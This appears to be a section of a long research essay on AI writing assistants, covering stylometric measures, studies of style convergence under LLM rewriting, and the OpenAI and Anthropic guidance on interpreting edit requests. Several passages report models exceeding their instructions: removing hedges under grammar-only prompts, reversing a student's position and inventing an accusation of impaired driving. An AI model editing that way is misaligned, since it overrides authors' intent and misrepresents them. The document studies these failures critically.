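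Researchers can't observe the letter a writer would have written on her own, but they could approximate it fairly closely by asking her to revise her draft after a week. They could also ask other people to revise the same draft, and have the assistant edit it without seeing any of these versions. If the assistant's edit is closer to her revision than to theirs, it has captured something particular to her. If it's equally close to everyone's, the assistant is probably applying a general idea of good writing.

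### A second-language writer who wants to sound native

A Polish nurse writes in a job application, "I am working on this ward since six years and I know to keep calm." He asks an assistant to make him sound like a native speaker. The assistant could write, "I have worked on this ward for six years and I know how to keep calm," or, "With six years of dedicated ward experience, I thrive under pressure."

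Both versions lose habits from his earlier English, some of which he wants to lose. His writing in Polish would be a better guide than his earlier English, at least to how blunt or formal he is. He also wants readers to stop noticing one thing about him without otherwise changing their impression of him. The first version is clearly better by that test, because the second makes him sound promotional when he is actually calm.

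His approval of the edit is less reliable than usual because he may not hear how far "I thrive under pressure" is from what he wrote. He is least able to check the edit in the very places where he needs help. Explaining the changes to him in Polish would make his approval more reliable. The standard of what he would write with more skill works unusually well here because it is fairly definite. It means what the same nurse would write after ten more years of English, not what an average native speaker would write, since some native speakers would never say they thrive under pressure.

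### An author who is trying to change style

Suppose a retired lawyer is writing a crime novel and wants to stop sounding like a lawyer. Her old documents are the wrong baseline, and she wants readers to form a new picture of her. Aiming for what she would write if she were more skilful helps only a little, because a more skilful version of her could write in many styles. "Less like a lawyer" rules out one style without specifying another, so the assistant can easily fall back on its default style.

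She can supply the missing direction herself by sharing a few pages she is pleased with or by choosing between two short versions of a paragraph. An assistant shouldn't guess it from general advice on good prose. In a dataset of academic writing that the next case draws on, one writer changed "believe" to "posit". An assistant that favors plain English would probably change it back.

If she wants to learn the new style, and not just have a book written in it, rewriting may be the wrong kind of help. Askell and colleagues generally accept reliance on an assistant, but they make an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities. The assistant could point out the sentences that sound like contracts and leave her to rewrite them. The pages she writes without the assistant would then show whether this had worked.

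### A writer whose intent forms during the writing

Many people find out what they want to say by writing, unlike the author discussed so far, who roughly knew beforehand. *SCHOLAWRITE* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded how ten computer science graduate students worked on five research papers over four months. A browser extension logged their keystrokes in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, and annotators sorted 61,504 edits into 15 purposes, such as generating ideas, producing text and improving clarity.

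The writers rarely finished planning before they started drafting, or drafting before they started revising. In 57% of working sessions they pursued three or more purposes. They deleted about half as many words as they added. From the first third of each project to the last, the number of stretches spent on clarity rose from 43 to 99, and the number spent on restructuring rose from 8 to 29. Stretches spent generating ideas fell from 23 to 11, but their average length grew from 1.6 to 2.5 minutes. The writers were still having new ideas near the end, and they were producing new text about as often as before.

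Le and colleagues call these purposes "intentions", but a purpose such as "clarity" is narrower than an author's intent, meaning what the author wants a text to claim. The log shows people moving among ideas, sentences and corrections, but not when they changed their minds. It also omits anything they planned on paper or in conversation, so it probably understates their early thinking. The ten participants were students in one field, and they may write differently from novelists or people with complaints about buses.

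Even so, the pattern is awkward for an assistant that treats the current draft as a statement of what the writer wants. Early polishing may make a sentence look settled when the writer was about to throw it out. The assistant also can't go by what she would have said with more time, because the extra time would change her intent. Her habits of language are a better guide, since she can change her argument and still sound like herself, but they don't show which argument she has reached.

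An assistant also can't easily predict what a writer will do next. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, the text before an edit and asked it to predict that edit's purpose. It scored 0.41 out of 1. Two human annotators agreed at 0.71, but they could also see the text after the edit, whereas GPT-5 had to predict from earlier text that a writer could reasonably edit in several ways. A small model trained on this data reached 0.64, so training explains some of the gap, and newer general models may do better. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-5 the purposes of all the edits in a session and had it rewrite the text accordingly. Its version was less like the writer's when sessions were longer or mixed more purposes.

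Such a writer has to endorse the text as a whole, late in the process. Approving a paragraph in the first week settles very little. An assistant can help by keeping rejected versions available, asking the writer now and then what the main argument is, and marking any claim it supplied so that the writer can decide whether to keep it.

In all three cases, the author's informed endorsement is the best standard of fidelity, because it still applies when she changes her language, her style or her mind. But she can easily endorse a text without knowing what has changed in it. Counting her writing habits can alert her to changes she missed, and other readers can tell her what the text now conveys. An assistant can draw good suggestions from a guess at what she would have written with more skill, but that guess is a poor reason to change her text without telling her.

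### Where the comparison with editors breaks

Much of what editors have worked out also applies to assistants. Like an editor, an assistant changes words that someone else is responsible for, so it can use levels of editing, ask the author about doubtful points and make every change easy to undo. A company that builds a writing tool on Claude can act like a publisher and restrict what Claude does by default, much as a newspaper imposes its house style on letters.

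An editor who prefers short sentences affects perhaps a few dozen authors a year, while a popular assistant with the same preference can affect millions of people at once. Even if each person approved the edits and each edit were an improvement, their writing would grow more alike. Of the four standards, only the one based on measurable habits would reliably detect this.

Editors such as Lish have strong tastes of their own, but an author can choose an editor for those tastes, and a good editor can set them aside. An assistant's default style comes with the product. In the experiments by Tripto and colleagues, once ChatGPT had paraphrased texts, the classifier usually attributed them to ChatGPT. On news articles, it scored 0.26 after one paraphrase when the original source counted as the right answer, and 0.65 when ChatGPT did.

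Editors have to limit their queries, while an assistant can ask a question and use the answer within seconds, or offer a light edit and a heavy one side by side. But an author who waits a fortnight for an edited manuscript sees it afresh, which a five-second wait doesn't allow. Editors also tend to get involved once there is a draft, whereas an assistant can produce a finished-looking paragraph before the author has decided what to think.

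Finally, an editor has a professional relationship with the author. Besides following any professional code, the editor usually has a reputation to protect and hopes to edit the author's next book. Some assistants remember earlier conversations, so they have some familiarity with a writer, but they have none of those reasons to be careful. Their nearest equivalent to a professional code is the developer's published guidance on how its models should behave.

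### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's version is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent as the first of five values; the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style and added a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

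*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which OpenAI describes two opposite failures it wants to avoid. A model that follows instructions only literally is little help in situations nobody foresaw, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may come to regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The same limit applies when an assistant tries to write what an author would have written given more time. It may suggest that a calmer letter might work better, but it may not make the letter calmer without saying so.

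Anthropic takes a similar line in its January 2026 constitution. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of their examples, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to its content would be too liberal a reading. They also want Claude to respect standards that a user wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language, and to point out other problems without necessarily fixing them, such as other bugs it notices while fixing one. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, they want Claude to ask.

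Both companies also defer to the user's choices. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can object to the way a user wants something done, but should then try to do it that way. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Both companies set limits for safety, but these rarely affect writing on a topic like a bus timetable.

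### What this implies for "improve this"

Suppose the woman pastes in her paragraph and types only "improve this". This request is vaguer than the one about an essay's flow because she doesn't say what to improve. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so are of little help with difficult cases. The woman's request is moderately difficult, but the two documents together provide a good part of the answer.

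The assistant should correct the errors and smooth any sentence that a reader would stumble over. It should leave her claims, her sarcasm and "botched" alone, because she would expect to keep them without having to ask, just as the programmer would expect to keep the same coding language. It should ask her the copyeditor's two questions, about the missed appointment and the date. It might add that the council may respond better to a calmer tone, but it should keep the letter angry if she wants it that way.

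If a writer said "keep my slang" ten turns ago, that instruction still applies. In the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a later instruction displaces an earlier one only if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, and the assistant's own messages have no authority. Mowshowitz found this order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new edition. So if the assistant added "serious difficulties" to an earlier version, the phrase's presence there is no evidence that she likes it. The assistant also shouldn't make her letter formal because she usually asks for help with formal reports. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants models to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it.

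One reasonable objection to this restraint is that some people who type "improve this" want a thorough rewrite and will find a few corrected apostrophes useless. Askell and colleagues insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. If the nurse had written that he had sent out forty applications without getting an interview, he would more plausibly have wanted a heavier edit. When nothing in the conversation indicates which the author wants, a light edit with an offer to go further is still the better first reply. The author can get a heavier edit with one more message, but can reverse one only after noticing what was lost.

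The companies' models don't always meet these aims. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story. Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude. The student's "perhaps" disappeared even though the instruction, to correct only the grammar, was much clearer than "improve this".

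## How rewriting moves prose toward a common style

The experiments by Tripto and colleagues couldn't show what rewriting does to one person's voice, because that requires a measure fine enough to tell individuals apart. The two main kinds of measure in stylometry, the statistical study of style, are counts of common words and models trained to recognise authors. Researchers have used both to look for style convergence, in which different authors' texts become more similar in style after a language model rewrites them.

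### Counting common words

The usual words to count are function words, such as "the", "but", "of" and "I". They hold sentences together and turn up whatever the topic, so their frequencies depend more on the writer than on the subject. In 2002 John Burrows used them to define a distance between two texts, now known as Burrows's Delta:

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\bigr|,\qquad z_i(A)=\frac{f_i(A)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

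Here $f_i(A)$ is how often word $i$ appears in text $A$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that word's frequency across a collection of texts. Each $z$ measures how unusual a text's use of one word is, and Delta averages the gaps between the two texts' $z$ values over the $n$ most common words.

Suppose writers use "but" an average of 5 times per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the woman with the bus letter uses it 8 times. Her $z$ for "but" is 2. If an assistant's version of her writing uses it 5 times, the $z$ falls to 0, a gap of 2. Suppose she also uses "the" 48 times, against an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, and the assistant raises this to 57. Her $z$ for "the" goes from −2 to −0.5, a gap of 1.5. Delta is the average of the two gaps, 1.75. Both changes moved her writing toward the average, and if everyone's letters were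 changed this way, they would converge.

Delta needs a lot of text, and the usual recommendation is 2,500 to 5,000 words, according to *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026). A letter to a newspaper is much shorter, and in a short text one extra "but" can change that word's frequency a great deal.

### Learned measures of authorship

LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) works better on short texts. Like the embeddings described earlier, it turns a passage into a list of numbers, but its developers trained it on authorship instead of meaning, pushing texts by the same person toward similar numbers and texts by different people toward different ones. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) explains that training on a wide range of authors should favour whatever stays constant in a person's writing, which is mainly style.

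LUAR was trained on millions of Reddit posts, but it also works on blogs. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that LUAR gave a higher similarity score to two texts by the same blogger than to two texts by different bloggers 76% of the time with one post and 96% of the time with five.

LUAR has two drawbacks. Topic still affects its numbers, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* warns that it may be impossible to separate topic from style completely. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) found that a version of LUAR tracked both, but style more closely. The numbers are also hard to interpret. Unlike Delta, LUAR can't show a writer that her "but"s have gone, only that something has changed. Measures built from readable grammar features avoid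 this problem, but they recognised authors less accurately in the tests in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025).

### The Idiolect Erasure Rate

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, used LUAR to find out how often an author is still identifiable after an AI rewrite. They built a profile of each author from old texts, then had LUAR match other messages to the nearest profile, first in the original and then in the rewritten version. Their Idiolect Erasure Rate (IER) is the difference:

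$$\text{IER}=\text{accuracy before rewriting}-\text{accuracy after rewriting}$$

The main test used 200 messages by 50 bloggers. LUAR attributed 163 of the originals to the right person, but 30 after a model had rewritten them all for clarity and professionalism. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15%, which gives an IER of 66.5 percentage points. Random guessing would get about 4 right, so the rewrites kept some trace of their authors.

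| Texts | Messages | Correct before | Correct after heavy rewriting | IER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 200 | 163 | 30 | 66.5 |
| Work emails | 80 | 57 | 15 | 52.5 |
| News articles | 100 | 71 | 70 | 1.0 |

The news articles are only an apparent exception, because each journalist covered a fixed beat and LUAR could still identify them by topic. When Malik and Awan used only function words, accuracy on the same articles fell substantially. An author can therefore remain identifiable after their writing has lost much of its voice.

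In a test with 20 of the bloggers, eight original messages per person were enough to identify everyone. With rewritten messages, accuracy levelled off at around 50%, even with more messages per person.

Lighter editing did much less damage. When the model corrected only spelling and grammar, the score of a simpler attribution method, which counts short runs of letters and words, fell 5 points on the blogs, or 10 messages out of 200. It fell 3.7 points on the emails, which could be chance. LUAR's score on the blogs fell 15 points after edits by an ordinary grammar-correction program. A third prompt asked the model to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice. This helped the simpler method, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify authors. Malik and Awan don't give an exact figure for that prompt.

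Their main rewriter was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but they also tried two commercial models on the heavy rewrite. GPT-4o-mini had an IER of 58.5 points on the blogs and 53.8 on the emails, and Gemini Flash had 60.5 and 52.5. The loss under heavy rewriting is therefore not limited to a tiny model, though neither commercial model is close to the best of late 2026. The poor result for the voice-preserving prompt is less certain, because the small model may be too weak to follow a subtle instruction about voice.

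Malik and Awan also don't compare AI editing with equally heavy human editing, which they list as future work. A line editor asked to make 200 blog posts clear and professional would presumably erase some idiolect too. The IER can therefore show how much of an author's measurable style an assistant removes, but not whether a person doing the same job would remove less.

### What changes in a rewrite

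van Nuenen used stronger models and measures that are easier to interpret. The texts were 300 personal narratives averaging 244 words, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every narrative three times. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone", and the last simply to rewrite it. That made 2,700 rewrites, which van Nuenen compared with the originals on 13 markers of style.

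Under the plain "improve" prompt, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns by 9% and the share of function words by 8%. Words got longer, and commas rose by 67%. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Vocabulary became more varied because the models replaced repeated words with alternatives.

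Together, these changes make the prose more formal and less like speech. They don't make it bad, and a teacher might well give it a higher mark. When a narrator wrote "I can't stop crying" about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed it to "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds much calmer. Gemini removed a finance executive's "gonna", and its version lost most of the sense that somebody was talking.

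Some models changed the prose much more than others. Van Nuenen measured the changes with Cohen's $d$, which expresses an average change in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average across the 13 markers was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. A writer's choice of assistant could therefore matter more than the wording of the prompt.

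Similar gaps appeared when van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source among the 300 originals, using patterns of letters and word length. This worked for 43 of GPT-5.4's rewrites (14.3%), but only five of Claude's and three of Gemini's. Guessing would match one. The test is hard because it relies on a single short text instead of a profile of the author. It also ignores content, which would have made most of the matches easy for a human reader.

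### What a request to keep the voice protects

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from $d = 1.11$ to $d = 0.76$, which is still close to large. Most markers kept moving in the same direction as they did without this instruction.

The benefit was very uneven. Besides the 13 markers, van Nuenen measured several features of how people tell a story, such as how often they explain things with "because". The table gives the reduction in effect size for some of the markers and some of these storytelling features.

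| Feature | Usual change in a rewrite | How much smaller with the voice prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | Fewer | 97% |
| Abstract nouns | More | 76% |
| Emotion words | More | About 55% |
| Word length | Longer | About 55% |
| Hindsight phrases, such as "looking back" | More | 33% |
| Causal words, such as "because" | Fewer | 17% |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | About 10–15% |
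| Share of function words | Smaller | About 10–15% |

van Nuenen suggests that such a prompt is better at stopping a model from adding things than at stopping it from removing them. That fits the emotion words, which the models usually add, and the first-person pronouns, which they usually cut. It doesn't fit everything. The models usually cut contractions too, yet the voice prompt brought the average change in contractions to about zero, and GPT-5.4 and Claude even added a few. One possible explanation is that contractions are an obvious sign of an informal voice, so a model can easily keep them when asked. Hardly anyone, by contrast, would think of the frequency of "of" as part of a voice.

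Asking the model to preserve the author's voice sometimes made things worse. One narrator noticed a stranger's worrying username and wrote, "I became worried." Claude changed this to "Something inside me shifted." It seems to have treated voice as something to add to the story, though the narrator's voice was already present in the plain wording. Overall, Claude's versions of the 300 texts were also more alike with the voice prompt than with the ordinary prompt.

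### Do different authors become more alike?

Texts converge when they come to differ less from one another. A shared direction of change doesn't prove that this has happened. If an assistant added five commas to every letter in the newspaper, the letters would still differ from one another as much as before.

The spread of styles did shrink in van Nuenen's data, but by less than the large effect sizes might suggest. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude reduced the variance of 78% of the 58 style features, Gemini 74% and GPT-5.4 60%. Claude's rewrites were 9% closer overall to their common centre than the originals were to theirs under the ordinary prompt, and 16% closer under the voice prompt.

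*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) found the same tendency in a larger study of older models. The researchers used everyday requests such as "Rephrase the following text" to have GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They scored each text's complexity using five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. According to their summary, rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21–50%. In one of the exceptions, the abstracts became somewhat more varied when Llama 3 was asked to use the best syntax and grammar.

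They also tested whether a classifier could still infer authors' traits from the rewritten text. On speeches from the US Congress, its score for guessing a speaker's age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.24. Its scores for party, gender, personality, empathy and moral values also fell but stayed above chance. After rewriting, the classifier more often mistook authors for people who were older, male, Democratic or less empathetic.

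Outside the laboratory, the evidence for convergence is weaker. Sourati and colleagues tracked 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts, in most cases from 2018 to late 2024. The variance of writing complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of apparently AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the decline for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result used 20 monthly lags on only 83 months of data, which is many for so short a series. The abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT existed.

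Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, also found that traces of a writer's native language began to fade before chatbots were common. They trained classifiers to guess a writer's native language from a research abstract, choosing among six languages and two varieties of English. The better classifier was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015, 65% for 2016–2022 and 63% for 2023–2025. Only the first drop was clearly more than chance, and it coincided with the spread of good machine translation. At least in academic English, chatbots seem to have continued a trend that other tools began.

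### Whose style the texts move toward

In English, the common style appears to be closer to American writing than to British or Indian writing. Before GPT-4o rewrote the pre-2016 abstracts in Utami and Sasano's collection, a classifier recognised 56% of the British-authored abstracts as British and 70% of the American-authored ones as American. After the rewrite, it recognised 11% and 77%, and it labelled more abstracts by non-American authors as American.

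Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found a similar shift without any rewriting. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

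Indian and American texts were more alike when written with AI suggestions, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. The Indian texts shifted more. Indians who used AI wrote more like Americans who didn't than Americans who used AI wrote like Indians who didn't. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two groups apart fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it.

Part of this reflects what people wrote about. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The leave emails had little room for such details, yet the classifier's accuracy fell even further on them, from 82.9% to 60%, though that comparison rests on only 53 emails without AI and 65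 with it. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the whole effect either, since Agarwal and colleagues found that errors dropped no more among the Indians than among the Americans.

These writers chose every suggestion they used and typed the rest themselves, but about half the characters in the Indian participants' texts still came from the model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites another experiment, by Doshi and Hauser, in which access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other.

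### Why it happens

Prose shifts toward a common style even when the prompt omits the word "improve", which could invite a model to apply some general idea of good writing. When van Nuenen used the prompt "Please rewrite the following story", all 13 markers still moved the same way, with an average effect 5% larger. A model might still treat any request for a rewrite as a request for better prose, which this test can't rule out. The amount of change the writer asks for does matter, since Malik and Awan found far less damage when the request covered only spelling and grammar.

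Another explanation is that models, which learn to predict likely words, replace unusual wording with common wording. Sourati and colleagues give this as one of two main causes. Van Nuenen's measurements of perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict, support this explanation, since all three models' rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals. But a larger drop in perplexity didn't always come with a larger change in style. GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity the most, by 23%, and changed the 13 markers the least, while Gemini lowered it by under 5% and changed them the most.

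Developers can raise a setting called temperature to make less likely words more common in the output. When van Nuenen tried three temperatures, the pattern of changes hardly differed. Whatever causes convergence has therefore already shaped the probabilities from which the software chooses, so the problem is not simply that it picks the most likely word at each step.

That points to training. Preference training is often suspected because it rewards whatever the people comparing replies like. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research arguing that these raters systematically prefer familiar text. In their own experiment, they had an open model, OLMo 32B, continue stories from The New Yorker at each stage of its training, and compared its continuations with the real ones.

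After its initial training, the model's style varied from story to story about six times as much as the human authors' did. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests with good answers, reduced that variation to 0.84 times the human level, and preference training reduced it to about half the human level. By the end of training, the model wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a New Yorker story or an amateur one from a free website.

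This is good evidence that preference training narrows style, but the larger drop came before it. Part of that earlier drop may come from a change in prompting, because Li and colleagues gave the untuned version only the story and gave the later versions an instruction as well.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, conclude that later training brings out and strengthens preferences that a model already has. They asked models for metaphors about time, hope and other subjects. An untuned model gave varied answers when it only had to complete a sentence. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it behaved much more like a chatbot, and one model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. They also tried to teach a model new metaphors during instruction tuning, such as time as a sandwich. With one example of each, the model adopted none of them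 and mostly went back to rivers. Their main experiments concern ideas, however, and a model could reuse stock metaphors and still leave the punctuation alone when it rewrites someone's letter.

Other comparisons of models before and after tuning disagree. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), an untuned model came closest to human variation in English. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no statistically significant rise in stylistic divergence across four pairs of models. This is weak evidence of no effect, because there were so few pairs and average divergence rose in three of them.

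Tuning can also make the same stylistic habit more or less common. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B used no em dashes, while an OpenAI model used 14 per 1,000 words. The untuned Llama used only four in about 8,000 words, so the drop to zero means little, but the gap between the two companies' models is large. Developers evidently have some control over their models' style.

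The evidence supports training after the first stage as a cause of narrower style, but it doesn't show that preference training alone is responsible. Instruction tuning seems to matter at least as much, and the favoured wording may come from the original training data. All of these training experiments had models write new text rather than revise drafts. A more direct test would give the same drafts to one model at each stage of its training and compare the rewrites. Van Nuenen tested only finished commercial models, so he couldn't separate the causes this way.

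### Familiar readers and privacy

The woman's sister recognises her letters by their opinions and jokes, not by counting function words, and has probably already heard about the hospital appointment. Much of that content could survive a rewrite that stops LUAR from reliably identifying the author. The sister might also notice one missing "Well", which hardly affects any count. Malik and Awan say that their rate measures whether a computer can attribute a text, not whether a person who knows the author would recognise it. Van Nuenen doesn't know which of the 13 changes readers notice.

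This objection limits what can be concluded about voice from the numbers, but they are still relevant. Most readers of a newspaper letter have never met its author and know the voice only from the text. Some of the measured changes are also easy to notice, such as "cannot" for "can't". The reader test described earlier would help separate the changes that matter from those that only a program detects.

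Some writers would be glad to be harder to identify. If the Polish nurse wanted to report unsafe staffing on his own ward, a distinctive style could identify him. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting student posts to reduce this risk. A model receives the points a post has to cover and other posts whose style it should copy, then writes a new version that replaces identifying details. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that hiding personal traits can protect people from surveillance and discrimination.

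An ordinary rewrite does little to hide who wrote a text, though. LUAR still identified some of the bloggers after heavy rewriting, and the news articles show how easily an author can be identified from the topic. The nurse would need to remove details that only someone on his ward could know. The woman writing the bus letter wants to be identified, since she is signing it. Malik and Awan propose that assistants let users choose how much of their measurable style to keep, which would suit both the nurse and the woman better than a fixed default.

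## How edits change what a text says

Changing "can't" to "cannot" changes how a sentence sounds but not what it claims. Other edits also change the claim, as when a student's "perhaps" disappeared from the essay on self-driving cars quoted earlier. That example comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, whose investigation of the problem is the fullest so far. In one study, models edited essays that people had already written, and in another, people wrote new essays with a chatbot available.

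### One draft, two revisions

The essays on self-driving cars come from a dataset that Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues describe in *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022). They recruited 86 people, mostly students, at two universities in Pittsburgh. The participants all read the same article, then wrote a newspaper opinion piece for or against the cars. A few days later, each received personal feedback from an expert and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021. Some may be older, since one writer calls a fatal Uber crash from March 2018 recent, but all predate ChatGPT.

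The writers' second drafts show what people did with the feedback when they had no AI to help. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and the same feedback to three models: gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku (version 3.5 in some of the paper's labels and 4.5 in others). Each model worked under five kinds of instruction:

- **General:** "Revise the essay."
- **Minimal:** "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count."
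- **Grammar:** "Revise this essay for grammar."
- **Completion:** treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay.
- **Expansion:** add detail and depth to the ideas.

The "minimal" label is misleading. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt calls for a complete rewrite of about the same length. The grammar prompt is closer to its label, although it has no instruction to leave everything else unchanged. In the main comparison, the model also had the expert's feedback, much of which was about content. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021) includes a sample comment that the essay's stance is unclear. Such a comment gives a model some reason to change the argument, even when the prompt is to fix the grammar.

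### How far the essays moved

Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the essays' embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The writers' own revisions moved their essays a short distance in many different directions. The models' edits moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the plot that contained no human essays.

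How far the edits shifted the essays depended heavily on the instruction. Without the expert feedback, gpt-5-mini's edits shifted them by 0.051 under the grammar prompt, 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt and 0.361 under the expansion prompt. Adding the feedback greatly increased the shift under the grammar prompt, from 0.013 to 0.042 on plots made with a different embedding model. According to the paper's abstract, grammar edits significantly alter meaning even when the model has expert feedback, but the feedback seems to be a large part of the cause.

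They also measured how much of the vocabulary each revision replaced, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It starts from the share of a text that each word makes up. If $P(w)$ is the share of word $w$ in the first draft and $Q(w)$ its share in the revision, the divergence measures how far each text lies from the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)},\qquad M(w)=\frac{P(w)+Q(w)}{2}$$

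The result is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. "Buses come every hour" and "Buses run every hour" share three of their four words and score 0.25. Word order makes no difference, so "The union blames the council" and "The council blames the union" score 0.

The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of gpt-5-mini's scored above 0.7. Under the "minimal" prompt, Haiku's average rose to 0.57, so it replaced more words than when it was simply asked to revise. (The paper calls its measure both a divergence and a distance. A Jensen-Shannon distance is usually the square root of the divergence, so the order of these scores is more reliable than their size.)

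In general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and raised adjectives by 57–90%. With the "minimal" prompt, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. People revising their own essays typically changed their use of each word class by less than 5%. Removing pronouns can change a claim. For example, changing "I would not buy one" to "consumers may hesitate to buy one" replaces a statement about the writer with a prediction about other people. The models also used more emotional language, both positive and negative, and more formal analytical vocabulary.

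### The student who would not buy one

One student's essay about self-driving cars opens with a crash. Friends of the student's roommate were driving to her twenty-first birthday celebration when they swerved on a slippery road and hit a tree. The student weighs the arguments for self-driving cars but remains wary and would not buy one, partly because "there is something very calming and enjoyable about driving". After the expert's feedback, the student took a firmer position and argued that society should not popularise the cars.

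When gpt-5-mini made a general revision of the same first draft, it moved the essay in the opposite direction. Its conclusion begins, "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". The narrator still won't buy a self-driving car, but only until "technical, legal, and educational gaps" have closed. The essay no longer mentions the pleasure of driving, so its narrator would have no reason to refuse a perfectly safe self-driving car, though the real student might well refuse one.

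The model also invented facts about the crash. The student never said what caused it, and mentioned alcohol only as one of the things that can affect drivers. The general revision attributes the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment", a serious accusation against injured people whom the student may know. In the expanded version, the narrator recalls "how ordinary that trip felt—laughing, distracted, in a rush", although the student wasn't in the car.

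The grammar edit was far more faithful. It kept the crash, the wariness and the enjoyment of driving, but it added a final sentence about "new risks and uncertainties" that wasn't needed to fix the grammar.

This essay also shows a weakness in using the author's second draft as the standard. The student's revision changed the position too, as authors are free to do, so distance from the first draft can't by itself count as lost intent. But the model couldn't have predicted the student's new position from the first draft, and a human editor would have asked the student about it.

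### Five ways to lose intent

The edited essays contain at least five kinds of loss:

| Loss | Student's draft | Edited version | Model and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | A self-driving car "will probably be electric" | "their inevitable electric propulsion systems" | gemini-2.5-flash, expansion |
| Added claim | Human error causes 94% of accidents | The same figure, now credited to a US government agency | Claude Haiku, expansion |
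| Softened position | "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" | gpt-5-mini, grammar |
| Lost anecdote or personal detail | Commuters wonder whether the boss will give them a break | "professional anxieties" | Claude Haiku, expansion |
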